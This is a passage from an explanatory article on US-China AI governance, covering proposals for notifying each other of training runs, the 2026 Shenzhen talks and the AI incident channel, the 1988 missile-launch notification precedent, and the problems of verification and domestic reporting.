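All three groups would eventually want some cooperation between the United States and China. MIRI's researchers estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them.

The US and Chinese governments met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but no public account of the talks seems to mention notifying each other of training runs. They had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).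 Three days before the leaders met, VOA (2026) reported that the incident channel was not yet operating.

After the meeting, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

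Advance notice of a training run would reveal more than an incident report, because a rival would learn a company's plans even when nothing had gone wrong. Trump seemed unwilling to go that far in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said of sharing AI with China that he was "not looking to open it up". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

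Giving notice without accepting limits commits a country to much less than a treaty would, and there is a precedent. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' warning before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including in tests. The agreement did not restrict the number of launches. But each side could also detect the other's launches, whereas neither the United States nor China can reliably detect the other's training runs. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn shared goals into claims that each could check, and concludes that practical arrangements still need research and testing.

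Governments would also need information from their own companies before they could pass any on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel, both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Sharing information about training runs would also require domestic reporting first, but the United States has had no federal requirement to report planned runs since Trump revoked the 2023 executive order.
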